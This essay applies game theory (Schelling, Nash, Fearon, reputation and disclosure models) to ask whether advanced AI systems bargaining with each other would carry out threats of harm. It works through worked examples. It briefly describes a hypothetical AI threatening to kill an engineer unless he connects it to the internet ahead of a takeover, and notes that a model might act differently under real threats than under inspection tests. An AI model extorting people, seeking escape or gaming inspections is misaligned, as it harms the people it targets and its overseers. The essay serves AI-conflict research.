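# Whether advanced AI systems would carry out the threats they make in bargaining

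## The claim that threats would rarely be carried out

In bargaining theory, a threat is a declared policy of harming another party, at some cost to oneself, unless that party meets a demand. Unions threaten strikes, creditors threaten lawsuits, and governments threaten sanctions and war. Economists and mathematicians have studied threats formally since about 1950. AI safety researchers have recently adopted their methods because AI systems may come to bargain with one another, on behalf of firms and states or for their own ends. The disputes could be large. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, gives examples that include dividing computing power, settling lawsuits, diplomacy between national AI projects, and setting the rules for space settlement.

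In such disputes, a system might try to get something from a rival by threatening to hurt conscious beings the rival cares about. Agential suffering is suffering that an agent causes on purpose, for instance by carrying out such a threat, rather than as a side effect of something else. One view is that we should expect almost none of it from advanced AI, because capable bargainers would almost never have to do what they threaten.

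### Alice, Bob and the terms

Let Alice be the threatener and Bob the target. Alice's demand is what she asks for, and Bob makes a concession if he gives it to her. Alice executes the threat if Bob refuses and she then does the harm she announced. The execution rate is the share of threats that the threatener executes. The share of all encounters that end in an execution is lower if some encounters involve no threat.

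People also use the word "threat" for milder statements. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the difference in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked, he wrote, is merely telling the other side what he would want to do anyway. The harder case is a threat to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do, either before the other side acts or after. Alice's threat is of this kind, because once Bob has refused, hurting him would only leave her worse off.

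She therefore needs a commitment, a step that binds her later conduct, and it has to be credible, meaning that Bob has good reason to believe it. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he really would refuse to go higher, and a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

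A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each party's strategy is its best reply to what the others in fact do, so no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash set out the idea in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). The outcome of an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

### The claim as a chain

The argument is that carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, that some deal exists which both parties would prefer, and that advanced bargainers would find it. It concludes that threats would rarely be carried out and that the resulting suffering would be negligible.

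By definition here, carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off. This rules out making threats that nearly always fail, but threats that often fail can still be worth making. Suppose Alice demands something worth 60 to her and would lose 10 by carrying out her threat. If she had to guess whether Bob would give in, the threat would be worth making as long as he refused fewer than six times in seven, because one gain of 60 offsets six losses of 10.

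There is also clearly a deal that both parties would prefer to the threat being carried out, but that does not mean they will reach it. If execution would leave Bob worse off by 80, he is better off handing over anything worth less than 80, and Alice is better off receiving anything at all. But many deals fall within that range, and the two disagree about which to choose. Schelling worried that at every point in such a range, at least one party would retreat if pressed, and the other knows it. He concluded that the logic of the situation does not determine the outcome, and that tactics such as commitment do.

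The claim therefore depends mostly on the step about capability. Some writers go further than the claim requires, arguing that capable agents would not threaten each other at all. Others doubt that capability is enough. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions under which research on preventing conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with at least roughly human breadth of ability) would be worth doing. Such research is useful only if AGIs would not always avoid costly conflict without help.

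### A bargain in which both sides know everything

A simple case makes the claim persuasive. Suppose that carrying out Alice's threat would leave Bob worse off by 80 and Alice worse off by 10. Both know this, and Bob knows that Alice has bound herself to follow through. She demands 60. For simplicity, assume that whatever Bob hands over is worth as much to her as to him.

| | Bob concedes | Bob refuses |
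|---|---|---|
| Alice has bound herself | Alice +60, Bob −60 | Alice −10, Bob −80 |
| Alice can still back down | Alice +60, Bob −60 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Bob knows which row he is in. In the upper row, where Alice is bound to carry out her threat, he concedes because he would lose 60 by conceding and 80 by refusing. He would concede to any demand below 80, so Alice's best demand is 79 or slightly more. In the lower row, where she is not bound, he refuses because he knows she will not accept a loss of 10 to punish a refusal that has already happened, and she does not carry out the threat. The threat is carried out only if Alice is bound and Bob refuses anyway, which does not happen when both are well informed.

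Either Bob pays or Alice lets the threat lapse, and in both cases nobody suffers the harm. Once Bob believes Alice, the 10 she would lose by carrying out the threat doesn't affect his decision. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, calls it a paradox of deterrence that how much a threat would hurt the threatener need not matter much, provided the other side believes it. The 1956 essay argues that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." Anything that makes Alice more certain to carry out her threat makes Bob more likely to pay. On this view, the stronger the commitments available to AI systems, the fewer threats they would carry out.

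### How a threat moves a bargain without being carried out

In the example, Alice names a price and Bob can only say yes or no. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to the more even case in which both parties make threats and demands. In the model, each party first picks a threat and binds itself to it, then names what it wants. If the two demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise, both threats are carried out.

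Threats matter in this model because they determine what failure would be worth to each side. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over failure. Suppose Bob has no threat of his own and pays Alice an amount *x*. With the numbers above, Alice's gain over failure is *x* + 10 and Bob's is 80 − *x*. The product (*x* + 10)(80 − *x*) is largest at *x* = 35. Bob would have paid nothing without the threat, so it shifts 35 units from him to Alice without being carried out.

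The figure of 35 is half the difference between the harm to Bob and the cost to Alice. If Alice had a harsher option that would cost Bob 120 and herself 40, the payment would rise to 40. She should prefer this option, although carrying it out would cost her four times as much, because she does not expect to carry it out. Other theories give the same payments as Nash's. Kalai and Kalai show in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide when both parties have complete information and can transfer value freely between them. In each of these solutions, the threat is not carried out.

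However, equilibrium reasoning alone does not establish that second result. Suppose Alice demands 90 while Bob insists that she pay him 20, so Alice's threat takes effect. Bob would have had to pay 90 to avoid a harm of 80, and Alice would have had to pay 20 to avoid a loss of 10. Neither could have gained by giving way alone, so this pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium in which the threat is carried out. Predicting the peaceful outcome requires a further argument about which equilibrium the parties will reach. Nash suggested one without pursuing it, and Abreu and Pearce later formalized it in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption that the parties reach an equilibrium. Its two AI systems may lock in incompatible demands, after which each does what it said it would do if bargaining failed.

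### What the example takes for granted

In the example, Alice gives up nothing to make her threat credible, and Nash's model makes the same assumption. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, observed that whether a party commits to its threat is in principle voluntary, and revised the model to make committing a choice. Humans have poor means of committing. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and even his house buyer's bet can fail, since the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. AI systems may do better. The 2026 essay suggests that tools for inspecting a system's inner workings could let others verify its commitments. Where such means are lacking, a threatener may have to carry out some threats to make the rest credible. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the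 audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets who might want one of them to resist, because punishing that one keeps the other nineteen in line. The extortionist would then carry out one threat in twenty without having made a mistake.

Alice also knows Bob's breaking point, the most he would give up to avoid the harm. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* makes a similar assumption by giving each bargainer full knowledge of the other's tastes and preferences. Alice can safely demand 79 because she knows Bob's breaking point is 80. If it were actually 70, Bob would refuse the same demand, and the commitment that was supposed to make carrying out the threat unnecessary would require her to carry it out.

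The outcome also depends on who commits first. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If each party knows the other's limit, the first to make a firm offer wins, and the other takes what is left. In the example, Alice moves first. If Bob had already bound himself to refuse and she had threatened him anyway, her commitment would only have made the harm to both of them certain. Schelling showed that the same thing can happen when the parties bargain by letter, because each can sign a binding offer before the other's arrives.

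Finally, Bob concedes whenever he would lose less by conceding than by suffering the harm. But he may lose more by conceding than the amount demanded. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an extortionist who asks for $10,000 may in effect be asking for much more, because a victim who pays encourages others to try. Suppose that Alice demands 60, and that conceding would bring further demands that take another 30 from Bob. He would then lose 90 by conceding, so he does better to refuse and lose 80.

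This last complication would not by itself make Alice carry out her threat. If she knows about the extra 30, she lowers her demand to just under 50 and Bob pays. She carries out the threat only if she overlooks the extra cost, or if Bob refuses as a matter of policy however low she goes. Of the four assumptions, knowledge seems to matter most. If Alice could see everything relevant about Bob, including any commitment he had already made, she would not bind herself to a threat that was going to fail, unless she had an audience to impress.

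### How many threats, what share, how much harm

Even if the example is a fair guide and threats are rarely carried out, it does not follow that the resulting suffering would be negligible. The expected harm is the number of threats made, multiplied by the share carried out and the average harm each of those does. If the parties make a million threats and carry out one in a thousand, they carry out a thousand threats. How much harm those do depends on what the targets care about and how much the threateners can do to it.

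Discussions often infer that threats are unimportant because they are rarely executed. But a lower execution rate doesn't even imply fewer executions. If targets give in easily, threateners might issue 1,000 threats and execute 1% of them, or ten. If targets are known to be stubborn, threateners might issue only ten threats and execute nine. The execution rate is 90 times higher in the second case, but there is one fewer execution.

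A threatener who is confident of never having to follow through has less reason to avoid making threats, so a low execution rate can accompany a large number of them. It also has little reason to keep them mild. In Nash's model, Alice gains by switching to the threat that would leave Bob 120 worse off, and Schelling remarked that for deterrence no threat is "too large", since a successful threat is never carried out. The conditions that make threats less likely to be carried out may therefore make those that are carried out more harmful.

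Schelling did allow that a threat can be so dreadful that the target doesn't believe it and ignores it. This matters because the sum should use the average harm of the threats that are carried out, which may differ from the average harm of all threats made. If targets give in to terrible threats and defy mild ones, the threats carried out will be milder than the typical threat. But if targets dismiss terrible threats as unbelievable, and the threatener has bound itself to act, the threats carried out will be among the worst.

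## A threatener that must follow through to be believed

Nobody gets hurt in the example of Alice and Bob because Bob knows that Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat. If he didn't know this, the threat would fail, because he would expect her to back down rather than make herself 10 worse off to leave him 80 worse off.

To make her threat credible, Alice has to change either what she would do after a refusal or what Bob expects her to do. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four techniques. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, or put up something valuable that it would forfeit by backing down. It can also make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, which is easiest if it actually is irrational.

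What makes Alice's threats credible affects how many she carries out. If she has bound herself to follow through, she harms Bob only when something goes wrong. If she relies on her reputation, she may harm one target to persuade the next. If she relies on a risk that neither side fully controls, the harm can happen while Bob is getting ready to pay.

### Binding devices

Schelling describes several ways to make a threat believable besides the house buyer's bet. A threatener can delegate the threat to an agent who is paid to carry it out and bears none of the costs. A driver can speed up until he can't stop, so that only the other driver can prevent a crash.

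The way an agent makes decisions can also commit it to carrying out a threat. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause from now on. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an agent that follows this theory might be unable to commit itself to carrying out a threat, so targets could ignore it. An agent that sticks to whatever policy would have been best to adopt in advance does not have this problem, as long as the target can tell that it decides this way.

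If Bob can see that Alice has bound herself, she ends up carrying out her threat only because of a mistake. She may misjudge Bob's limit or overlook a commitment he has already made. Schelling notes that she may also fail to get her message across, or Bob may be unable to do what she asks. After Bob refuses, both of them would like to undo her commitment, but Schelling points out that they may fail because they disagree about how to do it, since each way leads to a different outcome.

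### Threats that leave something to chance

Alice can also make a threat without having to decide whether to carry it out. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. If he instead rocks the boat so that it may tip over, the threat is more convincing, because he no longer has to choose to drown. Schelling also imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the other side complies. Each spin has a known probability of starting a total war, and the box's owner cannot stop it. Schelling uses "brinkmanship" to mean deliberately creating a shared risk of war that one does not completely control.

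A threat to create a risk of harm stays credible if Bob refuses, Alice creates the risk, and no harm follows. Bob learns little from that outcome, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next will be safer. If Alice had promised certain harm and then done nothing, she would have lost her credibility.

The drawback is that the risk is present from the moment she creates it. Schelling discusses a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the other side fails to comply. If Bob takes ten weeks to give in, the chance of disaster before he does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. If he could instead see that she was firmly committed, he would concede at once and there would be no disaster.

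Chance can also make a failed threat less harmful. Suppose Alice demands 20 and can bind herself to a lottery in which she harms Bob with probability *p* if he refuses. Bob would lose 80*p* on average by refusing, so he gives in if *p* is above one quarter. If he might refuse for reasons unrelated to the size of the threat, Alice does best by setting *p* just above that level. She would then lose about 2.5 on average when he refuses, instead of 10, and nearly three in four of her failed threats would end without harm. Schelling derives the general rule that a threatener should choose the lowest probability that still persuades the target. He notes that the rule is less reliable when targets differ in how much they would bear, because a higher probability then persuades more of them.

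### A reputation worth defending

Now suppose Alice cannot bind herself or set up a lottery, but she meets a new target every period, indefinitely. Each target who believes her hands over 20. If she backs down once, nobody believes her again. She values a gain next period at 0.9 times the same gain now.

If a target refuses, the threatener loses 10 by following through. If she backs down, she loses all her later gains, which are worth 20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 180 today. She therefore carries out the threat, although harming this target gains her nothing in itself. If *d* is her discount factor (0.9 here), her later gains are worth 20*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 10 whenever *d* is above one third, so she would have to be extremely impatient to back down.

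Reputation is worth more to a threatener who bargains often. With a discount factor of 0.99, Alice's reputation would be worth 1,980, and she would accept a loss of nearly that much to keep it. An AI system that struck many bargains a day would discount the next one very little, so it could have strong reasons to follow through on its threats.

If every target believes Alice and would rather pay 20 than lose 80, she never has to carry out her threat. But some targets might refuse however much they stood to lose, for instance on principle. If a share *r* of her later targets did so and she punished them all, she would gain 20 − 30*r* per period on average, and her reputation would be worth nine times that. She would keep punishing refusals as long as her reputation was worth more than the 10 she loses each time she punishes, which is the case when *r* is below about 63%. If she had no reputation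 to lose, she would punish none of them.

Alice can also build a reputation in small steps. Schelling suggests splitting one large threat into a series of small ones and carrying out the first few as lessons. A donor that threatens to end all aid may not be believed, but it can cut aid slightly each time the recipient misuses some. This raises the share of threats that are carried out and reduces the harm each one does.

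### The chain-store paradox

The argument for following through assumed that there would always be another target. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, studied a case where there is a last one. In his game, a chain store faces one possible rival in each of several towns, and the rivals decide in turn whether to enter. When one enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which hurts them both. Fighting the early rivals to scare off the later ones seems sensible for the store.

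In the last town, however, the store has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market. The last rival knows this and enters whatever happened before, so a price war in the second-to-last town would achieve nothing either. The same reasoning applies to the town before that, and so on back to the first. Every rival enters and the store never fights. Selten thought this conflicted with how people would plausibly behave, and that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain the difference.

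Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explained why a rational store might fight rivals that enter its markets. They assumed that the rivals see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing a market. A strong store always fights. A "weak" store prefers to share, but it can fight to pass for a strong one. If it ever shares a market, the rivals conclude that it is weak, and every later rival enters.

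A tiny doubt is enough because each price war increases it. Suppose a rival gains as much by sharing the market as it loses in a price war. It enters only if it thinks the chance of a war is at most one half. If a war follows, Bayes' rule implies that later rivals must at least double their estimate of the chance that the store is strong. An estimate of one in a thousand can double only nine times without exceeding 1. So with more than ten rivals left, the next one stays out, because it knows that even a weak store would fight.

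In this model, the store makes many threats and carries out very few. Suppose the rivals put the chance that the store is strong at one in ten. By Kreps and Wilson's formulas, nobody enters until three rivals are left. A weak store then fights the first of these with probability one third. Over the whole game it fights less than half a price war on average, whether it started with ten rivals or ten thousand. If it had only three rivals from the start, and they put the chance at one in a thousand, it would fight the first about three times in a thousand and otherwise give in.

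The result depends on patience, just as Alice's choice did. In Kreps and Wilson's model, *a* is the gain from keeping a rival out divided by the cost of a price war, and a weak store gives in at once if its discount factor is below 1/(*a* + 1). Alice's gain is 20 and her loss is 10, so *a* is 2 and the threshold is again one third.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches similar conclusions, but its rivals are unsure about something different. They suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. Some rivals in the model may have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are sure of a price war, and early in the game the firm fights them. These rivals are like the targets who refuse Alice on principle. To keep a reputation that deters other targets, a threatener has to harm the ones it can't deter.

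They also found that if the series of rivals never ends, there are many possible equilibria. For example, if no target will ever believe Alice whatever she does, she gains nothing by following through, so she never does. Her reputation of 180 therefore depends on targets treating her past conduct as a guide to her future conduct, and a small doubt about her motives gives them a reason to.

### When both sides have a reputation

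Bob might also want a reputation for never giving in. Kreps and Wilson also studied a store and a single rival who are each unsure whether the other is the kind that never backs down. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will stop first, even if both are almost certain to lose money in the meantime.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) applied this idea to two parties dividing a sum of money. Each party has a small chance of being inflexible, meaning it demands a fixed share and will never accept less. A flexible party has good reason to pretend to be inflexible, because once it reveals that it is flexible, the other can wait for it to give in. The result is a war of attrition in which each party holds out and gives in at some random moment.

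Levin's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining and Reputation*, give formulas for a simple version of the model. Suppose that both parties discount the future at the same rate *r*, that both demand a share *s* greater than one half, and that each is inflexible with probability *z*. Each then gives in at a rate of *r*(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) per period, which makes the other party indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer.

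Suppose both parties demand 60% of the sum, discount at 10% per period, and each have a 1% chance of being inflexible. Each then gives in at a rate of 0.2 per period, so they reach agreement after about two and a half periods on average. A flexible party expects to end up with 40% of the sum's initial value, the same as if it had given in immediately, so the delay wastes about a fifth of the total. If both demanded 90%, the average wait would be about 40 periods and the waste about four fifths. They fail to agree only if both are inflexible, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

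In this model, the parties lose only time by waiting. But many threats are of harm that continues until someone gives in, as in a strike or a blockade. Schelling observed that a threat meant to make someone act, rather than refrain from acting, often has to take this form. If harm accumulates during the wait, the execution rate in the example would be 100% counting every dispute that involves some harm, but 0.01% counting only those in which the harm never ends. The average length of the disputes would be a better guide to the suffering involved.

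Abreu and Gul found that the delay disappears as the chance of inflexibility falls to zero, if each party can choose among many possible demands. A party can then put the other in the weaker position by asking for a moderate enough share, and the weaker party gives in at once. Two AI systems that were almost sure of each other's flexibility would therefore settle quickly. Delay is a problem when there is a substantial chance that a system will hold out forever.

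### What following through does to other relationships

In Alice's example, the only effect of her reputation is that later targets pay her. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the signals sent by threats can help or hurt the threatener. Carrying out a threat makes others fear the threatener and makes its next threat more credible, as when a member of the mafia gains respect by following through. But threatening people also shows a willingness to be highly uncooperative, which makes others less willing to cooperate and rules out later trade with the target. The essay tentatively concludes that signalling hurts the threatener in most cases, although this is "far from clear".

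In the example, Alice's reputation is worth 180 and following through costs 10, so she would back down if following through also lost her more than 170 in trade with others. Whether she would lose that much depends on who sees her follow through. A threatener that gains mainly from trade may have much more to lose this way than one that gains mainly from extortion.

The same essay describes a hypothetical AI that demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world. After taking over, it would have no reason to punish him and no later targets to impress. To make the threat believable, it would need some way to bind itself in advance, and the engineer may be unable to check whether it had done so.

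### Whether AI systems would need reputations

If Bob could inspect Alice's program and see that it will carry out her threat, he would not need to look at what she did to earlier targets. If her later targets could inspect it too, she would not need to carry out a threat against one target to convince the others. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* simplifies bargaining by considering two systems at a time and assuming that all their commitments are fully credible, so reputation plays no part.

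Partial transparency may not be enough, though. Kreps and Wilson report an observation by Milgrom that reputation effects can arise even if every rival knows that the store is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. A rival then stays out because it fears that the store will fight to keep the others guessing. For inspection to remove Alice's motive for making examples of targets, the targets would have to know what Alice is like, know that the others know it, and so on.

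Another drawback of verifiable commitment is that the threatener can no longer relent. Suppose Bob fails to comply only because he never received Alice's demand. If Alice relies on her reputation, she can still let him off, and she may lose little by doing so if later targets can see that he never received it. If she has bound herself irrevocably, she harms him anyway.

Alice could try to solve this by writing exceptions into her commitment. But Schelling warned that any loophole the target can see makes a threat less credible, so he advised leaving as little room for discretion as possible. If Alice will relent whenever her demand seems to have gone astray, Bob has an incentive to claim that it did, so an exception is safe only if she can check that the mistake is real.

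But a commitment can work without being absolute. If Alice demands 20 from Bob and threatens him with a loss of 80, he pays as long as he expects her to follow through more than a quarter of the time. She could therefore let off almost three quarters of those who refuse, including everyone with a plausible excuse. If she demanded 60, she could let off only a quarter, and if she demanded 79, almost nobody. A system that demands as much as its threat can extract therefore can't make exceptions when something goes wrong.

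## A threat to a target whose breaking point is unknown

Alice could demand as much as Bob would pay because she knew how much he would lose if she carried out her threat. Usually Bob knows this better than she does. Economists call information that one party has and the other lacks "private information".

Private information is central to the theory of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fighting harms both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. In one example, two parties are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each party, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon found two convincing explanations of why rational leaders might still fail to agree on such a split. They may have private information and reasons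 to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep to a deal.

In Fearon's model, one state takes as much of a disputed territory as it likes, and the other accepts this or goes to war. If the first state knows how much the other will tolerate, it takes exactly that much and there is no war. If it doesn't know, taking more territory gains it more if the other side gives way, but "the larger the grab, the greater the risk of war". Fearon shows that a state that is not too afraid of war will usually take some risk.

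### Alice's best demand

Alice faces the same trade-off. Suppose that only Bob knows how much he would lose if she carried out her threat, and that Alice considers every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. Her belief is calibrated, meaning that among many such targets, one in ten would lose less than 10, two in ten less than 20, and so on. She makes a single demand *x* and has bound herself to carry out the threat if Bob refuses, although she would lose 10 by doing so.

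Bob pays if he would lose more than *x* by refusing. He therefore refuses with probability *x*/100 and pays with probability 1 − *x*/100. Alice gains *x* when he pays and loses 10 when he refuses, so her average gain is

*x*(1 − *x*/100) − 10(*x*/100) = *x*(90 − *x*)/100.

This is zero at *x* = 0 and *x* = 90, and largest halfway between, at *x* = 45. Bob refuses a demand of 45 whenever he would lose less than 45, so the execution rate is 45%.

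| Alice's demand | Share of targets who refuse | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 14 |
| 45 | 45% | 20.25 |
| 60 | 60% | 18 |
| 80 | 80% | 8 |

If she raises her demand by 1, then out of 100 targets, about 100 − *x* pay her 1 more, and one who would have paid now refuses. With that target, she loses the *x* she would have received plus 10 from following through. Raising the demand is worthwhile as long as 100 − *x* is more than *x* + 10, which is true when *x* is below 45. Fearon's appendix gives the same condition for a wide class of beliefs about the other side's costs.

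If following through would cost Alice 50 instead of 10, her average gain is *x*(50 − *x*)/100. Her best demand falls to 25, the execution rate falls to 25%, and her average gain from threatening falls from 20.25 to 6.25. The cost of following through didn't affect her demand when she knew Bob's limit, but here a higher cost lowers it. If she also had to pay 10 to bind herself to a threat, she would make the one that costs 10 to carry out but not the one that costs 50.

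Neither party makes a mistake in this example. Alice correctly expects 45% of her targets to refuse, and a Bob who would lose 30 is right not to pay 45. Once he has refused, both of them would prefer a payment of 20 to the harm. But if Alice accepted less after a refusal, targets who would otherwise have paid 45 would also refuse, to get the lower price.

### How much Alice has to know

Now suppose Alice knows that Bob's loss is between 80 and 100. If she demands 80, he always pays. If she demands 81, 95% of such targets pay 1 more and 5% refuse. Each refusal costs her the 80 she could have had plus another 10. On average she would gain 0.95 and lose 4.5, so she does better by demanding 80. The execution rate is then zero, even though she doesn't know exactly how much Bob would lose.

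| Bob's loss is between | Alice's best demand | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 20 and 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 40 and 100 | 45 | 8% |
| 80 and 100 | 80 | 0% |

With an execution cost of 10, the rate reaches zero once Alice can rule out any loss below 45. Fearon proves that some risk of war always remains if the first state's costs are low enough, but his model allows for an opponent who would lose almost nothing by fighting. If Alice can rule out such targets, her best demand may be one that is certain to succeed.

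An AI system that predicts other systems well might therefore carry out few threats, but its targets would not necessarily be better off. For example, if Bob would lose 90 from the threat being carried out, he pays 45 when Alice knows only that his loss is between 0 and 100, but 80 when she knows it is at least 80.

### Who suffers the harm

The targets who refuse are those with the least to lose. In the first example, they lose 22.5 on average, compared with 50 for all targets. Since 45% of targets refuse, Alice causes about 10 units of harm per threat. If she loses 50 by following through, she causes only about 3.

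However, these figures measure Bob's loss relative to how much he values what Alice wants from him. Fearon notes that the costs of war in his model also reflect how much each state values what they are fighting over. If Bob would rather be harmed than pay 30, he may not mind the harm much, or he may care a great deal about what he would have to hand over. In the second case, the threats Alice carries out could cause as much suffering as any others.

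Alice also has a reason to make her threats harsher. Suppose she could double the harm to Bob, but this would also double her own cost. Bob's loss is now between 0 and 200, following through costs her 20, and her best demand is 90. The execution rate is still 45%, but she gains twice as much and does twice as much harm. With full information, harsher threats hurt nobody as long as they work, but here nearly half of them fail.

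A lottery reduced Alice's losses from failed threats when she knew how much Bob stood to lose, but it doesn't help her here. If she threatens to harm Bob with probability one half, her best demand and her average gain both halve, and 45% of targets still refuse, so she prefers to threaten certain harm.

### Why Bob cannot simply tell her

Alice could ask Bob how much he would lose. But however much that is, Bob would like her to think his loss is small, so that she demands less. Fearon adds a stage to the model in which the second state can announce what it would fight over. If some announcement led the first state to demand less, every opponent would make it, and it would reveal nothing. As long as the first state doesn't choose randomly between demands, it demands the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war is unchanged.

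One of Fearon's examples is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted this warning because they knew Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany was also hiding its own position. Its chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor.

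States can make their statements more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing troops. This works only if a less determined state would be unwilling to do the same. Actions that create a real risk of war meet this condition well, so Fearon concludes that costly signals don't generally remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it.

### Proof instead of talk

Advanced AI systems might be able to prove things that human negotiators can only claim. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied what happens when a party can prove facts but cannot fake them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* considers a salesman who can show or withhold data about his product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that any withheld data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to show everything. This is called unravelling. If only the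 sellers of the best products showed their data, buyers would think less of all the others, and the best of those would then want to show theirs too.

If this applied to Bob, Alice would know his limit and never have to carry out her threat. But while the salesman gains by proving that his product is good, Bob gains nothing by proving exactly how much he would lose, because Alice would then demand practically all of it. If the threatened harm is 30, he loses 30 by suffering it and practically 30 by proving his limit and paying.

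Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study cases like this, in which full disclosure never makes the disclosing party better off. One example is a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to him before a monopolist sets a price. Bob is in much the same position, since he is buying his own safety. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang find that unravelling to full disclosure is only one possible equilibrium in such cases. Equilibria with partial or no disclosure can also exist, and which one occurs depends partly on what the other party infers from silence.

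In Alice's example, partial disclosure works surprisingly well. Suppose Bob can prove that his loss is below 45 without showing the exact figure. Alice's best demand from targets with losses between 0 and 45 is 17.5. She still demands 45 from everyone else, and they all pay. If Bob can also prove that his loss is below 17.5, her best demand falls to 3.75, and if he can prove that it is below 3.75, a threat is no longer worth making. With all three proofs available, every target she threatens pays.

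| What Bob proves | Execution rate | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 20.25 | 34.9 |
| Which of the four ranges his loss is in | 0% | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| His exact loss | 0% | 50 | 50 |

Both parties do better when Bob proves only the range than when he proves nothing. But proving nothing is also an equilibrium. If Alice responds to any partial proof by assuming the highest loss it allows, Bob has no reason to offer one, and she carries out 45% of her threats. Full disclosure also ends the harm, but it leaves Bob worse off on average than if he could prove nothing.

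### Disclosing only on certain terms

Bob would have less to fear from proving his limit if he could control what Alice did with the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can make disclosure conditional in this way. Each player submits a device that can respond to the other players' devices. If the others have submitted the devices it expects, the device reveals its player's private information to them and carries out the agreed action. If another player has submitted something else, the device reveals nothing to that player and punishes them.

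For instance, Bob's device might reveal his loss only if Alice's device is bound to demand half of it, up to a maximum of 45. Alice would then receive 24.75 on average instead of 20.25. Whatever his loss, Bob would do at least as well as if he had revealed nothing, and nobody would be harmed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that equilibria of this kind can achieve any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include both efficient and wasteful ones, so the theorem shows that the parties could avoid harm but does not predict that they will. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that uses computer programs, which avoids a weakness of the abstract devices. An abstract device cooperates only with the particular devices it recognizes, so it would not cooperate with a different one that behaved in exactly the same way.

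DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the need for conditions on disclosure with two countries on the verge of war. The second country may be strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors from the first country could confirm its strength, but they would also learn where to attack. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong rival goes to war rather than admit the inspectors. With conditional disclosure, the strong country can avoid war by admitting inspectors only if the first country has committed not to exploit what they find. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that the abilities they assume were beyond the AI systems of the time.

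Fearon describes a similar problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately, partly because it had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and states rarely publish their war plans because an enemy who knows them can fight better.

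Bob may face the same difficulty with Alice. To prove how much a threat would hurt him, he may have to show her what he cares about, and she could use that information to design a worse threat. A condition that only limits her demand would not prevent this, so he would also need her to commit not to use the information against him later.

### Facts that Bob cannot prove

Milgrom's result requires that communication is free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. If some targets can't prove anything, Alice can't treat silence as a sign that Bob has a lot to lose. Suppose half her targets can't prove anything and the other half can prove their exact loss. There is an equilibrium in which those who can prove a loss below 45 do so and pay the amount of that loss. Alice demands 45 from everyone else. She carries out her threat against 45% of the targets who can't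 prove their loss, which is 22.5% of all the threats she makes.

Proving a preference may also be harder than proving a fact about the world. Inspectors can count tanks, but Bob's breaking point depends on how he would weigh a harm against a payment. If Bob is a neural network, inspectors may not know where in the network to look for this preference. They could simulate threats and record when he gives in, but he might behave differently under a real threat. His developers would also have a reason to train him to rarely give in during these tests.

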